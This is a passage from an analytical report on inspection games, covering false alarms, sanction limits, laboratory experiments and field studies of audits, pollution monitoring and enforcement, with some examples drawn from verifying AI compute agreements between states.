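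Commitment has the same effect as in the game without errors. Suppose that tests are free and that the inspector loses 50 from an undetected violation, 10 from a detected one and 5 from a false alarm. If she commits to her test, the manager complies and her only losses are from false alarms, which average 0.08 per period. Without commitment, the false alarm probability α is the same, but the manager pollutes with probability 0.8% and her average loss rises to 0.39.

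Avenhaus and Okada consider it important that the first step needs no payoffs, because often even their range can't be estimated. The second step needs two ratios, L/F and g/F. Technical experts from both sides could therefore agree on a test before anyone decides how many false alarms to tolerate.

### False alarms over time

Avenhaus and Krieger argue that an inspector should choose the α that best serves her purpose rather than the conventional 1% or 5%. They work this out for a year with a single visit, which the inspectee cannot observe. He gains steadily from a violation until she detects it, and detection and false alarms each bring him a fixed loss. She announces α at the start. If some values of α make him comply, she should choose the lowest of them, since her only losses then come from false alarms.

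The next table applies their formula to an inspectee who loses 6 when the inspector detects a violation and 1.5 when she raises a false alarm. A violation shifts her measurement by 1.5 standard deviations.

| Gain from a violation that lasts all year | Values of α at which he complies |
|---|---|
| 9 | above 4% |
| 12 | above 18% |
| 14 | between 49% and 87% |
| 15 | none |

An inspectee with a gain of 9 is deterred by the conventional α of 5% but not by the equally conventional 1%. With a gain of 14, a low α misses too many violations and a very high α makes compliance too unpleasant. Few inspectorates could keep operating with a false alarm probability of 49%, so in practice the last two inspectees are equally hard to deter. Avenhaus and Krieger find the same three patterns (a minimum α, a range of α, or no α that works) when the inspectee can watch for the visit.

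They add that nobody has yet used this procedure in practice, because it requires knowing both sides' payoffs, and they regard it as mainly of theoretical interest. When false alarms are possible, the best dates for an unobserved visit also depend on how the cost of a false alarm compares with the gain from violating.

If inspections have no end date, an average waiting time is more useful than a probability per year. Avenhaus and Okada show that, for payoffs that change slowly over time, the inspector can fix the average time between false alarms at an honest site and then choose the test that detects a violation soonest. Suppose she measures something every day, with independent errors, and a violation shifts each result by 2.5 standard deviations for as long as it lasts. With a daily α of 1%, she has a false alarm every 100 days on average and detects a violation after an average of 1.8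 days. With a daily α of 0.1%, the figures are 1,000 days and 3.6 days. The lower α therefore makes false alarms ten times rarer and delays detection by less than two days. But if a violation is over within a day, the lower α reduces her chance of detecting it from 57% to 28%.

### When most alarms are false

Even a very low α produces many false alarms if the inspector runs enough tests. Systems for checking AI computing would screen millions of workloads a day even with sparse random sampling, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states could monitor each other's data centers. Suppose an inspector screens one million workloads a day and ten of them are violations. Her test has an α of 0.1% and a β of 20%. It raises about 1,000 false alarms and eight genuine ones, so only 0.8% of the alarms are genuine. For half the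 alarms to be genuine, α would have to be 0.0008%.

This is called the base-rate effect, and successful deterrence makes it stronger. In the leadership game nobody violates, so every alarm is false. A low share of genuine alarms therefore doesn't show that the tests are useless.

It does make them hard to act on. In *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (2022), the detector raises an alarm only if the probability of innocence, given the message it has received, is below a set limit. If the inspector applied such a rule to her 1,008 daily alarms with a limit of 50%, she would dismiss them all, and her test would not deter violators who knew this.

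The inspector can remove most false alarms by applying a second test only to workloads that have already raised an alarm. Suppose this test has an α of 1% and a β of 10%, and its errors are independent of those of the first. About ten false alarms and seven genuine ones remain, so 42% are genuine. Together, the two tests have an α of 0.1% × 1%, or 0.001%, and a β of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If the first test costs one cent per workload and the second ten dollars, the daily cost rises from 10,000 to about 20,000 dollars. Applying the second test to every workload would cost 10 million dollars a day.

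Confirming alarms with a second test leads to more misses, but the inspector can avoid some of them by making the first test more sensitive. Suppose that in the river example the inspector follows every alarm with a laboratory analysis whose α and β are both 5%, and that only a confirmed alarm costs the plant anything.

| First alarm at | Combined α | Combined β | Required inspection probability | Visits to compliant plants that need the laboratory |
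|---|---|---|---|---|
| High readings | 0.25% | 24% | 33% | 5% |
| High or raised readings | 1.5% | 10% | 28% | 30% |
| All but normal readings | 3% | 6% | 27% | 60% |

The most sensitive setting, which was the worst of the three on its own, now needs the fewest visits. Whether it is also the cheapest depends on the price of a laboratory analysis. If an analysis costs a tenth as much as a visit, the two sensitive settings cost about the same, and both are cheaper than the strict one. If an analysis costs as much as a visit, the strict setting is the cheapest.

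These figures assume that the two tests fail for different reasons. If one in ten of the 1,000 false alarms in the computing example had a cause that also set off the second test, such as a corrupted log that both tests read, about 109 false alarms would remain instead of ten. Requiring confirmation also makes evasion easier, because the inspector acts only if both tests raise an alarm, so an evader needs to get past only one of them.

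### Disbelief and excuses

Inspectors who investigate hundreds of false alarms may stop investigating. If they follow up only half of the high readings at the river, α and the chance of catching a polluter both halve, and the required inspection probability doubles from 32% to 65%. If they follow up less than 32% of them, even constant testing no longer deters the manager.

An inspectee may have reason to cause false alarms. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) considers an attacker who can influence both the false alarm probability and the miss probability. In one version, a cautious defender limits the false alarm probability under the worst possible interference. A state could trip the sensors harmlessly for months until inspectors treat alarms as routine, and then commit a violation.

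A violator can also admit the anomaly and blame the equipment. The working draft on compute verification calls this the attribution problem. When a record fails to match its digital fingerprint, the cause may be a covert violation, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or software that mishandled an unusual case. If violators can plausibly blame malfunctions, deterrence suffers. But an inspector who treats every fault as deliberate will soon destroy the agreement. The draft cites the mistaken certainty about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

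Accepting a violator's excuse weakens deterrence in the same way as leaving a detected violation unpunished. If the inspector at the river accepts every honest manager's explanation but also accepts half of the polluters' explanations and lets those polluters keep their gains, the required inspection probability rises from 32% to 62.5%, even though false alarms no longer hurt anyone.

The draft proposes testing the system before deployment to learn which false positives are typical and where they come from. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each with more disclosure and closer investigation, that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. This seems sensible, although the draft leaves the design of these steps as an open question for readers.

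If the inspector knew the normal rate of malfunctions, she could judge excuses together. Suppose honest equipment produces one unexplained anomaly a year on average, and the anomalies are independent. The chance of five or more in a year is then only 0.4%, so she can reject the series even if she could not have rejected any single excuse. Counting doesn't help against a violator who needs only one violation, so the investigation of each anomaly has to be good enough to detect such a violation by itself.

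### Sanctions that honest parties will accept

So far the inspectee has had no way to opt out. A state or company that can refuse to join an agreement will weigh the benefits of membership against the risk of a false accusation. That risk is greatest if sanctions follow directly from an alarm, without an investigation to clear the innocent.

Suppose every alarm leads to a sanction S, whether or not the accused has violated, so that F and L are both equal to S. Membership is worth V to a compliant party before false sanctions, and staying outside is worth nothing. Two conditions then limit the sanction:

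- To deter violations, S must be at least g[1 − p(1 − β)] / [p(1 − β − α)].
- To keep compliant parties in the agreement, S must be no more than V/(pα).

With g = 10, V = 2 and an inspection probability of 50%, the three settings of the river test give these limits.

| Alarm at | Smallest sanction that deters | Largest sanction that honest parties accept |
|---|---|---|
| High readings | 16 | 80 |
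| High or raised readings | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| All but normal readings | 25.9 | 6.7 |

Only the strict setting allows a penalty that deters violators without also driving honest parties away. The other two allow none, even if the inspector knows every payoff exactly. Raising the penalty seemed to have no downside for a committed inspector with a perfect test, but false alarms put an upper limit on it.

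Reducing false alarms lowers the smallest sanction that deters violations and raises the largest one that honest parties will accept. Reducing misses does only the first. The range of workable sanctions also depends on V, which may depend on who else has joined. If a major developer stays out of an agreement on AI training, for example, the restraint the agreement secures is worth less to its members. Under the strict setting, no sanction meets both limits once V falls below 0.4, so one refusal may lead to others.

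Adding a confirmation stage before any sanction considerably widens the range of workable sanctions. With the laboratory analysis from the earlier example, the strict setting allows any sanction between 16.4 and 1,600. The two sensitive settings, which had no workable sanction before, now allow 12.4 to 267 and 11.6 to 133, respectively.

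## Laboratory experiments on inspection games

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can calculate the equilibrium rates before anyone plays. Tsebelis's claim is a good one to test because it is specific. If the inspector has not committed to an inspection rate, a heavier penalty should reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged.

### Heavier punishment for theft

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this on 196 subjects in Leipzig. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the design and results in detail. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half then played as inspectees and half as inspectors for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. Each inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points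 and costing the victim 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one inspectee, and received 10 if that inspectee had stolen. A caught thief kept the loot but paid a penalty of 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

In this report's notation, g is 5 and L is 1 or 20, so the inspection probability should be 5/6 (83%) under the light penalty and 5/25 (20%) under the heavy one. An inspector breaks even when half of the inspectees steal, so the theft rate should be 50% under both penalties. The table gives the range of the middle half of the 15 rounds in each condition.

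| | Predicted | Observed, light penalty first | Observed, heavy penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, heavy penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, light penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, heavy penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15, according to slides from a talk by Rauhut (2006), *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*. In equilibrium, theft would not have changed and inspections would have fallen by 63 points. As Tsebelis argued, inspectors inspected less when the penalty rose, but the decrease was far too small to cancel the deterrent effect.

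The inspectors' mistake explains why inspectees stole less under the heavy penalty. Under the light penalty, inspections were so rare that stealing gained 1.5 to 2 points on average, and most inspectees stole. Under the heavy penalty, inspections were so common that stealing lost 4 to 7 points. Theft should have fallen much further than it did, because an inspectee who understood the odds would never have stolen.

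Low stakes may have contributed to the inspectors' sluggishness. A point was worth 10 cents to an inspectee but only 2 cents to an inspector. At the observed theft rates, choosing wrongly cost an inspector about 4 cents at most, while a theft under the heavy penalty cost the thief 40 to 70 cents on average. Inspectors with more at stake might have come closer to the predicted rates.

In 2015, Rauhut followed this up with a 200-subject experiment that varied the inspectors' reward for catching a thief. In equilibrium, a larger reward should reduce theft and leave inspections unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspections also increased. In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as their opponents', while in equilibrium they would respond only to their opponents'.

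### Noise in the decision

Rauhut and Junker looked for an explanation by simulating players who made mistakes. The players know nothing about their opponents' payoffs. Inspectees remember how often they have been inspected, inspectors remember how often their inspectees have stolen, and each player picks the action that would have paid better. When players make no mistakes, the average rates of inspection and theft match the equilibrium, although they swing widely around it. Trial and error can therefore produce the equilibrium rates without strategic reasoning, at least over the 1,000 rounds of the simulation. Real subjects had 15 rounds at each penalty level, and Rauhut found that they learned slowly.

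Rauhut and Junker then added random noise in two ways. Noise in the players' estimates of their opponents' behavior did not reproduce the laboratory results at any level. Noise in the decision itself did, when it had about the same weight as the comparison of payoffs. This noise pulls the inspection and theft rates towards 50%. Under the light penalty, inspections fall short of 83%, so stealing becomes profitable and theft rises above 50%. Under the heavy penalty, inspections are frequent enough to make stealing unprofitable, and theft falls below 50%.

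This fits well, but the experiment was a weak test because the predicted theft rate was 50%, the same rate players would produce by tossing coins. A design with a different predicted rate, such as 20%, would have separated the two explanations better. Rauhut and Junker also acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

They conclude that punishment deters crime because people are imperfectly rational. I think this is true only if the inspector is free to change her inspection rate. If she has committed to a rate, a heavier penalty also deters a perfectly rational inspectee. The Leipzig inspectors acted partly as if they had committed to a rate, because they kept inspecting more often than was worthwhile after the penalty rose.

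Noisy decisions also matter to an inspector who does commit. In theory, everybody complies as soon as she exceeds the deterrence threshold, which was 20% under the heavy penalty. If inspectees instead follow Rauhut and Junker's noisy rule, with equal weights and payoffs scaled by the largest possible loss, theft falls in a straight line:

| Committed inspection probability | Theft, perfectly rational inspectees | Theft, noisy inspectees |
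|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 56% |
| 20% | 0–100% (indifferent) | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 38% |
| 60% | 0% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

No inspection rate is a safe minimum against such inspectees. Each extra visit prevents some thefts, so the inspector has to decide when another visit is no longer worth its cost.

### Fines, bonuses and repeated play

An authority can make compliance more attractive by fining violators or by paying a bonus to those it finds complying. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) notes that standard theory predicts fines will reduce violations and bonuses will increase them, even though the two look equivalent to the inspectee.

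The reason is what each does to the inspector. Take an employee who can work or shirk and an employer who can inspect, with these payoffs in points:

| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer inspects | employer 30, employee 20 | employer 10, employee 15 |
| Employer does not inspect | employer 45, employee 20 | employer 5, employee 35 |

In equilibrium, the employer inspects 75% of the time and the employee shirks 75% of the time. If a shirker who is caught must pay the employer a fine of 10, inspections become more profitable, so shirking only has to reach 50% to justify them. If the employer instead pays a bonus of 10 to every employee she finds working, inspections become more expensive and shirking rises to 83%. The equilibrium inspection probability falls to 50% in both cases. Fines also reduced shirking in the 2014 study's laboratory experiment.

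The same team used the payoffs in this table for a longer experiment, reported in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016). It kept 178 subjects in fixed pairs for at least 70 rounds. In some versions, the employer could also punish or reward the employee after a round. Each point she spent took three points from him or gave him three, and she could spend up to five. Some of these versions allowed this only after an inspection, and others allowed it after any round.

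| Employer's extra powers | Inspections | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a single round | 75% | 75% |
| None | 70% | 46% |
| Punish, only after inspecting | 56% | 29% |
| Punish at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward, only after inspecting | 76% | 29% |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% |

Even without extra powers, employees shirked much less than in the single-round equilibrium. They gave up little by working, since at an inspection rate of 70%, shirking was worth about 21 points and working 20. Single-round payoffs explain the employers' behavior less well, because with 46% shirking, inspecting earned them about 6 points less on average than not inspecting. An employer who meets the same employee again has a reason to accept this loss, because his later behavior may depend on whether she inspects now. In theory, fixed pairs can do much better still. For example, the employer could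 stop inspecting and tolerate shirking every few rounds, with both sides returning to the single-round equilibrium if either breaks the arrangement. The pairs in the experiment fell well short of this.

Rewards without inspections worked best. A maximum reward raised an employee's payoff from 20 to 35, the same as an unobserved shirker earned, and left the employer with 40 points instead of the 30 she would have had after an inspection. When employers did not inspect and the employee worked, they rewarded him 95% of the time, usually with the maximum. Punishment seems to have worked mainly as a threat. When employers could punish only after an inspection, employees who had just received the maximum punishment shirked in the next round 48% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had been caught but not punished.

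Two features of the design limit what an inspectorate can learn from the success of rewards. First, employers could tell from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, even without inspecting. A treaty inspector lacks that information, so rewarding a state without inspecting it would also reward a successful violator. Second, the result depended on the three-to-one leverage. When a point spent on rewards or punishments changed the employee's payoff by only one point, Nosenzo and colleagues found no significant difference from the version without extra powers.

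### Can people randomize?

A group can match the equilibrium rate even if nobody in it randomizes. If half of the inspectees always steal and the other half never do, the theft rate is 50%. The Leipzig subjects differed less than this. Rauhut and Junker's estimates of individual differences imply that when the typical inspectee stole half the time, about a sixth of inspectees stole more than 75% of the time and another sixth less than 25%. An inspector who met the same people repeatedly could have exploited these differences, but the Leipzig inspectors were matched with new inspectees each round.

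The game has attracted neuroscientists because players randomize in a mixed equilibrium, where no single action is best. This is awkward for the usual account of how brains make decisions, in which a decision-maker represents how desirable each action is and picks the best. Dorris and Glimcher (2004) start from that account in *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*, which used the work-or-shirk game.

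Monkeys playing against a computer show what follows from this. *Matching pennies* is a simpler game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so both should choose each side half the time. According to a review, *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, rhesus monkeys faced three versions of the computer opponent:

- One chose each side half the time whatever the monkey did. The monkeys developed a favourite side, which cost them nothing.
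- Another exploited any preference for one side. The monkeys then chose both sides equally often, but tended to repeat a choice that had won and to switch after losing.
- The last also exploited such patterns from one choice to the next. The monkeys became less predictable again.

The monkeys randomized only as much as their opponent forced them to. Similarly, if the parties an inspectorate inspects aren't trying to predict its visits, it may develop habits without noticing, and a serious evader could exploit those habits later.

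Chimpanzees came closer to equilibrium than people did in an inspection game played on touch screens. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* found that the chimpanzees' choice rates differed from equilibrium by an average of 2 percentage points, compared with 13 for two groups of humans. Players saw only squares on the left and right of the screen, and learned their opponent's choice after each round. Even when average rates are this close to equilibrium, there can still be patterns in the order of choices, as there were with the monkeys.

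Suppose an inspector with such a pattern visits a site in 25% of periods, as the one-site game requires with g = 10 and L = 30, but never twice in a row because she feels that would look like harassment. The chance of a visit is then zero in the period after a visit and one in three in all other periods. Her average is still correct, but an inspectee who has noticed the habit violates right after each visit and gains 10 every time. A random number generator costs almost nothing and avoids this problem, provided she follows it even when it sends her back to the site she just visited.

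### What evaders believe about inspections

An inspectee usually knows the penalty, because it is in the law or the treaty, but has to guess the inspection rate. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, asked whether people infer the rate from the penalty. Their online experiment had 675 participants in groups of three. One member, the potential offender, could take 1,500 points, worth about 9 euros, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. If detected, the offender lost the points and paid a sanction of between 100 and 1,900 points. A second member, the enforcer, bought a detection probability of between 25% and 85%. Depending on the version, the enforcer, the third member or a computer chose the sanction. The potential offender knew the sanction but not the detection probability, and earned a bonus for guessing the probability correctly.

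Enforcers bought more detection at higher sanctions when a participant had chosen the sanction, but not when the computer had drawn it at random. The increase is the opposite of what Tsebelis predicts, but his model doesn't apply directly, because these enforcers earned nothing by catching anyone. A selfish enforcer would always have bought the cheapest level of detection, 25%, so those who bought more must have had a motive other than money, perhaps a wish to support the stance that a severe sanction expressed. Evidence for the highest sanction is also limited, since only four groups chose it.

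Potential offenders did not anticipate this. About a third expected more detection at higher sanctions, a third expected less, and the rest expected no change or had no clear pattern, so average expected detection stayed flat as sanctions rose. An inspector who wants people to know that she inspects often should therefore tell them, because she cannot rely on them to infer it from a severe penalty.

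Higher sanctions nevertheless reduced taking. Friehe and colleagues' regression implies that in the version with separate officials, about 74% of those who expected little detection took the money when the sanction was 100, and about 32% did when it was 1,300. At 1,300, taking was profitable on average for anyone who expected a detection probability below 54%, so about two-thirds of this group passed up an expected gain. Presumably some disliked the risk and others disliked taking money from a charity.

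Other experiments on stealing give conflicting results about whether severity deters. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015), the expected probability of punishment strongly influenced potential violators, but the size of the sanction did not. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis* (Hörisch and Strassmair, 2008), groups facing a stronger combination of probability and severity stole more, except when the deterrent was very strong, but selfish subjects responded as deterrence theory predicts. A weak penalty may therefore be worse than none for people who would have behaved well anyway, although the Leipzig results show no sign of this.

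### Planning for an evader who misjudges the odds

If evaders misjudge the inspection plan, the inspector might do better by planning for their mistakes. In the earlier example with three sites and 0.3 visits per period, the equalized plan held a single evader's gain to 2.2. Suppose he has watched the inspector only briefly and expects probabilities halfway between her real ones and an even split of 10% per site. He then underestimates the risk at A, the site with the most to gain. The inspector can exploit this by moving visits from B to A.

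| Visits (A, B, C) | Actual gain of the misinformed evader | Gain of an evader who knows the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized: 0.195, 0.105, 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Tailored: 0.235, 0.065, 0 | 0.6 | 3.7 |

The tailored plan relies on a guess about how the evader thinks. The equalized plan gives him no more than 2.2 whatever he believes, because no site offers more. An inspector who faces thousands of casual evaders, such as ticket dodgers, can test a tailored plan and drop it if it fails. Against a government with an intelligence service, I would keep to the equalized plan.

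An evader may also behave well for a while to make the inspector relax. Psychologists use the inspection game to study how people reason about what an opponent will infer. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, participants made 150 choices between working and shirking against a computer that they believed was a person. As the title indicates, this reasoning ability survived damage to a part of the brain behind the forehead. Behaving well to make an inspector relax doesn't work if she draws her visits from a fixed lottery, because the evader's behaviour doesn't change the odds of a visit.

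### From students to states

Most of these subjects were students, and the average payment was only 13 pounds in the repeated game and 15 euros in the charity experiment, where about three in ten participants were not students. A company deciding whether to hide a violation worth millions can pay analysts to estimate the inspection rate, and a government can spend months on the decision. Both should make fewer random errors than a student who chooses in seconds. The Leipzig inspectees violated roughly 40% to 50% of the time when violating was clearly unprofitable, and I would not expect a state to violate a treaty that often when violating was just as unprofitable.

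Laboratory inspectors have an easier job than real ones. Their checks never miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and in Leipzig they learned after every round whether the inspectee had stolen, even if they had not checked him. Real inspectors rarely find out what they have missed, so they have less to learn from. They also work within budgets and staffing plans that change slowly. For these reasons, the laboratory result I most expect to find in real agencies is that inspectors respond slowly to changed penalties.

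It also matters whether subjects keep the same partner. The Leipzig design, with new partners each round, resembles police and passing drivers. A treaty inspector deals with the same few governments for decades, which is closer to the fixed pairs of Nosenzo and colleagues. Employees in those pairs shirked less than the single-round equilibrium predicts, even when the employer had no extra powers, so theory based on single encounters may overstate violations where both sides expect to meet again. But these employees gained the same 15 points from every undetected round of shirking, whereas a state that needs to cheat only once, for example to complete a weapon, has much less reason to protect the relationship.

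## Field studies of inspection frequency and predictability

Field researchers need a measure of violations that doesn't depend on the inspector, so they can tell whether people are complying more or hiding violations better. To get one, they have dug into roads, measured air quality by satellite and sent disguised shoppers to buy illegal fish. They also need inspections to vary for reasons unrelated to the violations. Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and fewer inspections could make inspections appear to cause violations.

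### What more inspections achieve

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically worth about 8,800 dollars. A government agency normally audited about 4% of such projects, but in 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting. After construction, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and he compared the road's estimated cost with the village's accounts. His team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without any theft.

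In villages without a promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with one. This difference is not quite significant at the usual 5% level, but it is when Olken includes the culverts and retaining walls built with the roads. He puts the effect at about eight percentage points, or 30% of what was missing. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had already had a first audit during construction did not differ significantly from those that had not. The effect therefore seems to have come from the threat of an audit, the mechanism assumed in inspection games, and not from anything the auditors corrected.

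Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when inspection was certain, apparently because punishment was far from certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly irregular paperwork, such as missing receipts. Irregular paperwork was associated with missing money but could not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. This matches the one-site game, where even constant inspection fails to deter if punishment is unlikely enough.

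Olken's results for village heads also fit that game. Where the head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose from a public scandal, an audit reduced missing spending to an estimated 6%. Olken didn't assign the elections at random, so these villages may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the effect is in the direction that theory predicts for a committed inspector, and these auditors had promised to come.

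Olken compared only two audit rates, 4% and 100%, so his experiment can't show whether 50% would have done nearly as well. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish income tax experiment that varied the probability in finer steps. Over 40,000 taxpayers were selected, and a random half of them were thoroughly audited. The following year, randomly chosen taxpayers from both halves received letters threatening an audit. The letters had a significant effect on self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher audit probability.

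These letters come close to inspector leadership. If all taxpayers had the same deterrence threshold, compliance would jump as soon as the stated probability passed it. Compliance that rises with the stated probability fits better with thresholds that differ between people, or with noisy decisions like those in the Leipzig experiment.

There was almost no evasion to deter when a third party, such as an employer, also reported a taxpayer's income to the authorities. Kleven and colleagues put the evasion rate for such income at 0.3%. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, they conclude that tax evasion is low in advanced economies more because of third-party reporting than because of moral reluctance to cheat.

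Third-party reports make detection likely even with few inspections. Suppose a taxpayer would lose three times his gain if caught, so he evades only if the chance of being caught is below 25%. If the agency relies on audits alone and audits 2% of returns, he evades. If it also compares every return with the employer's report, it notices nearly every false figure, and he complies even at the same audit rate. Doubling that rate to 4% would not change his decision in either case. The comparison is useful only if the employer has no reason to help him evade.

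### Random or targeted visits

Extra inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for some industrial plants, on condition that the regulator assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants between 2009 and 2011, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network for field experiments. The plants with extra visits complied only slightly more than the others.

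The regulator did not choose its own visits at random. Duflo and colleagues found that half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In a 2014 version of the study, they estimated that the costs of regulation fell largely on extreme polluters, defined as plants with emissions at least five times the legal standard. The extra visits did not increase the number of extreme polluters found or the number of costly penalties. On average, an inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group.

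The random visits therefore went mostly to plants that had little to fear from them. Suppose a plant that moderately exceeds the standard saves 10 by leaving its filters off, and ends up only 2 worse off than a compliant plant if an inspector finds out. Its deterrence threshold is 10/12, or 83%, so raising the chance of a visit from 20% to 40% gives it no reason to switch the filters on.

Duflo and colleagues then used a model fitted to the experiment to compare visits chosen by the regulator with the same number of random visits. The chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much. A modest ability to pick targets can produce such a ratio. If one plant in ten is an extreme polluter, and only visits to extreme polluters reduce pollution, 10% of random visits have an effect. A regulator who picks an extreme polluter 30% of the time therefore achieves three times the reduction with the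 same number of visits.

This agrees with the theory for many independent firms, under which visits should go where they prevent the most harm. However, the threefold advantage comes from a simulation, and the experiment added random visits to a programme that was already targeting the worst plants. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much the plants polluted. Random visits can help correct that, but a comparison of pollution prevented per visit leaves out this benefit. Targeting by reputation was probably easier here than it would be against a careful evader, because a plant with old equipment pollutes every year and cannot easily appear clean.

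### Schedules that people can predict

Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides a national test of a fixed inspection schedule. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particles in the air only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Around these sites, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, and Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day.

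The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Counties near the limit had more at stake, because a county over it faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for highways. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since cities were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less.

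A gap of 7% is large enough to hide a violation. A county whose monitor averaged 14.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre would have had a true average of 15.4, above the limit of 15 at the time. This assumes that the gap lasted throughout the period that counts towards the limit, and that pollution on the ground changed by the same percentage as the satellite measure.

The theory of timing predicts much more evasion than Zou found. Someone who controlled all of a county's emissions could clean up every sixth day and ignore the limit on the other five. Actual polluters did this much less, probably because the penalties depend on the county's air as a whole, so a single factory gains little from its own restraint. Cutting pollution for one day is also easier for some industries than for others. Large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were most likely in places with many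 wood product manufacturers, which often run below capacity.

The EPA chose a regular cycle partly because random dates would have cost more to administer. Daily monitoring would solve the problem, but it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day, according to EPA figures from 1993. Random dates would need no more samples than the regular cycle, but they would not stop anyone who can switch the monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether more than 1,300 American monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments had issued pollution alerts. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City had a sampling rate 33% lower on alert days.

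A predictable place can be as useful to an evader as a predictable date. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) tested this with drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations always set up their checkpoint on the road where the police chief expected to catch the most drunk drivers, on the best day of the week. Others moved it among the three most promising roads on random days, and a control group ran no campaign. The main round, in 2011, covered 183 police stations. Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect.

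Banerjee and colleagues report the same figures in a 2024 revision. They note that earlier, non-randomized studies of checkpoints, mostly from rich countries, also found about 17% to 20% fewer accidents. The number of drunk drivers caught per night stayed level at rotating checkpoints and declined at fixed ones. The accident figures suggest that many drunk drivers had changed roads to avoid the fixed checkpoints, though from arrests alone the police might have concluded that those checkpoints were working better.

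The case for concentrated crackdowns assumes that drivers don't move their offences elsewhere. In Rajasthan they had other roads available, so covering several worked better for the police. The fixed checkpoints were predictable in both place and day, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. Fish vendors travel in groups to different street markets on different days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 of 106 such groups once or twice a week, on either a regular or an irregular schedule. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Shoppers working for the researchers tried to buy hake, including any that vendors kept out of sight.

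| Inspections | Groups of vendors | Change in the share of stalls selling hake, compared with untreated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | 39 | −6 points |
| Irregular schedule | 44 | −19 points |
| Once a week | 49 | −16 points |
| Twice a week | 34 | −7 points |

The upper and lower halves of the table divide the same 83 groups in different ways. The irregular schedule reduced sales significantly more than the regular one (p = 0.036), with the same number of visits per week. Vendors on a regular schedule could learn which market the inspectors preferred and sell their hake at the other. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found more hake in markets and on weekdays where a vendor had not met an inspector. They treat this as weaker evidence because the fisheries service chose which market to visit within each group.

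### How evaders learn and adapt

The other half of the table seems to contradict the models, in which an inspector who visits more often deters at least as well. In Chile, two visits a week appeared to deter less than one. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute this to vendors learning from the visits how to avoid fines. Some vendors hid their hake in a cooler and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine anyone who gave this excuse. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it.

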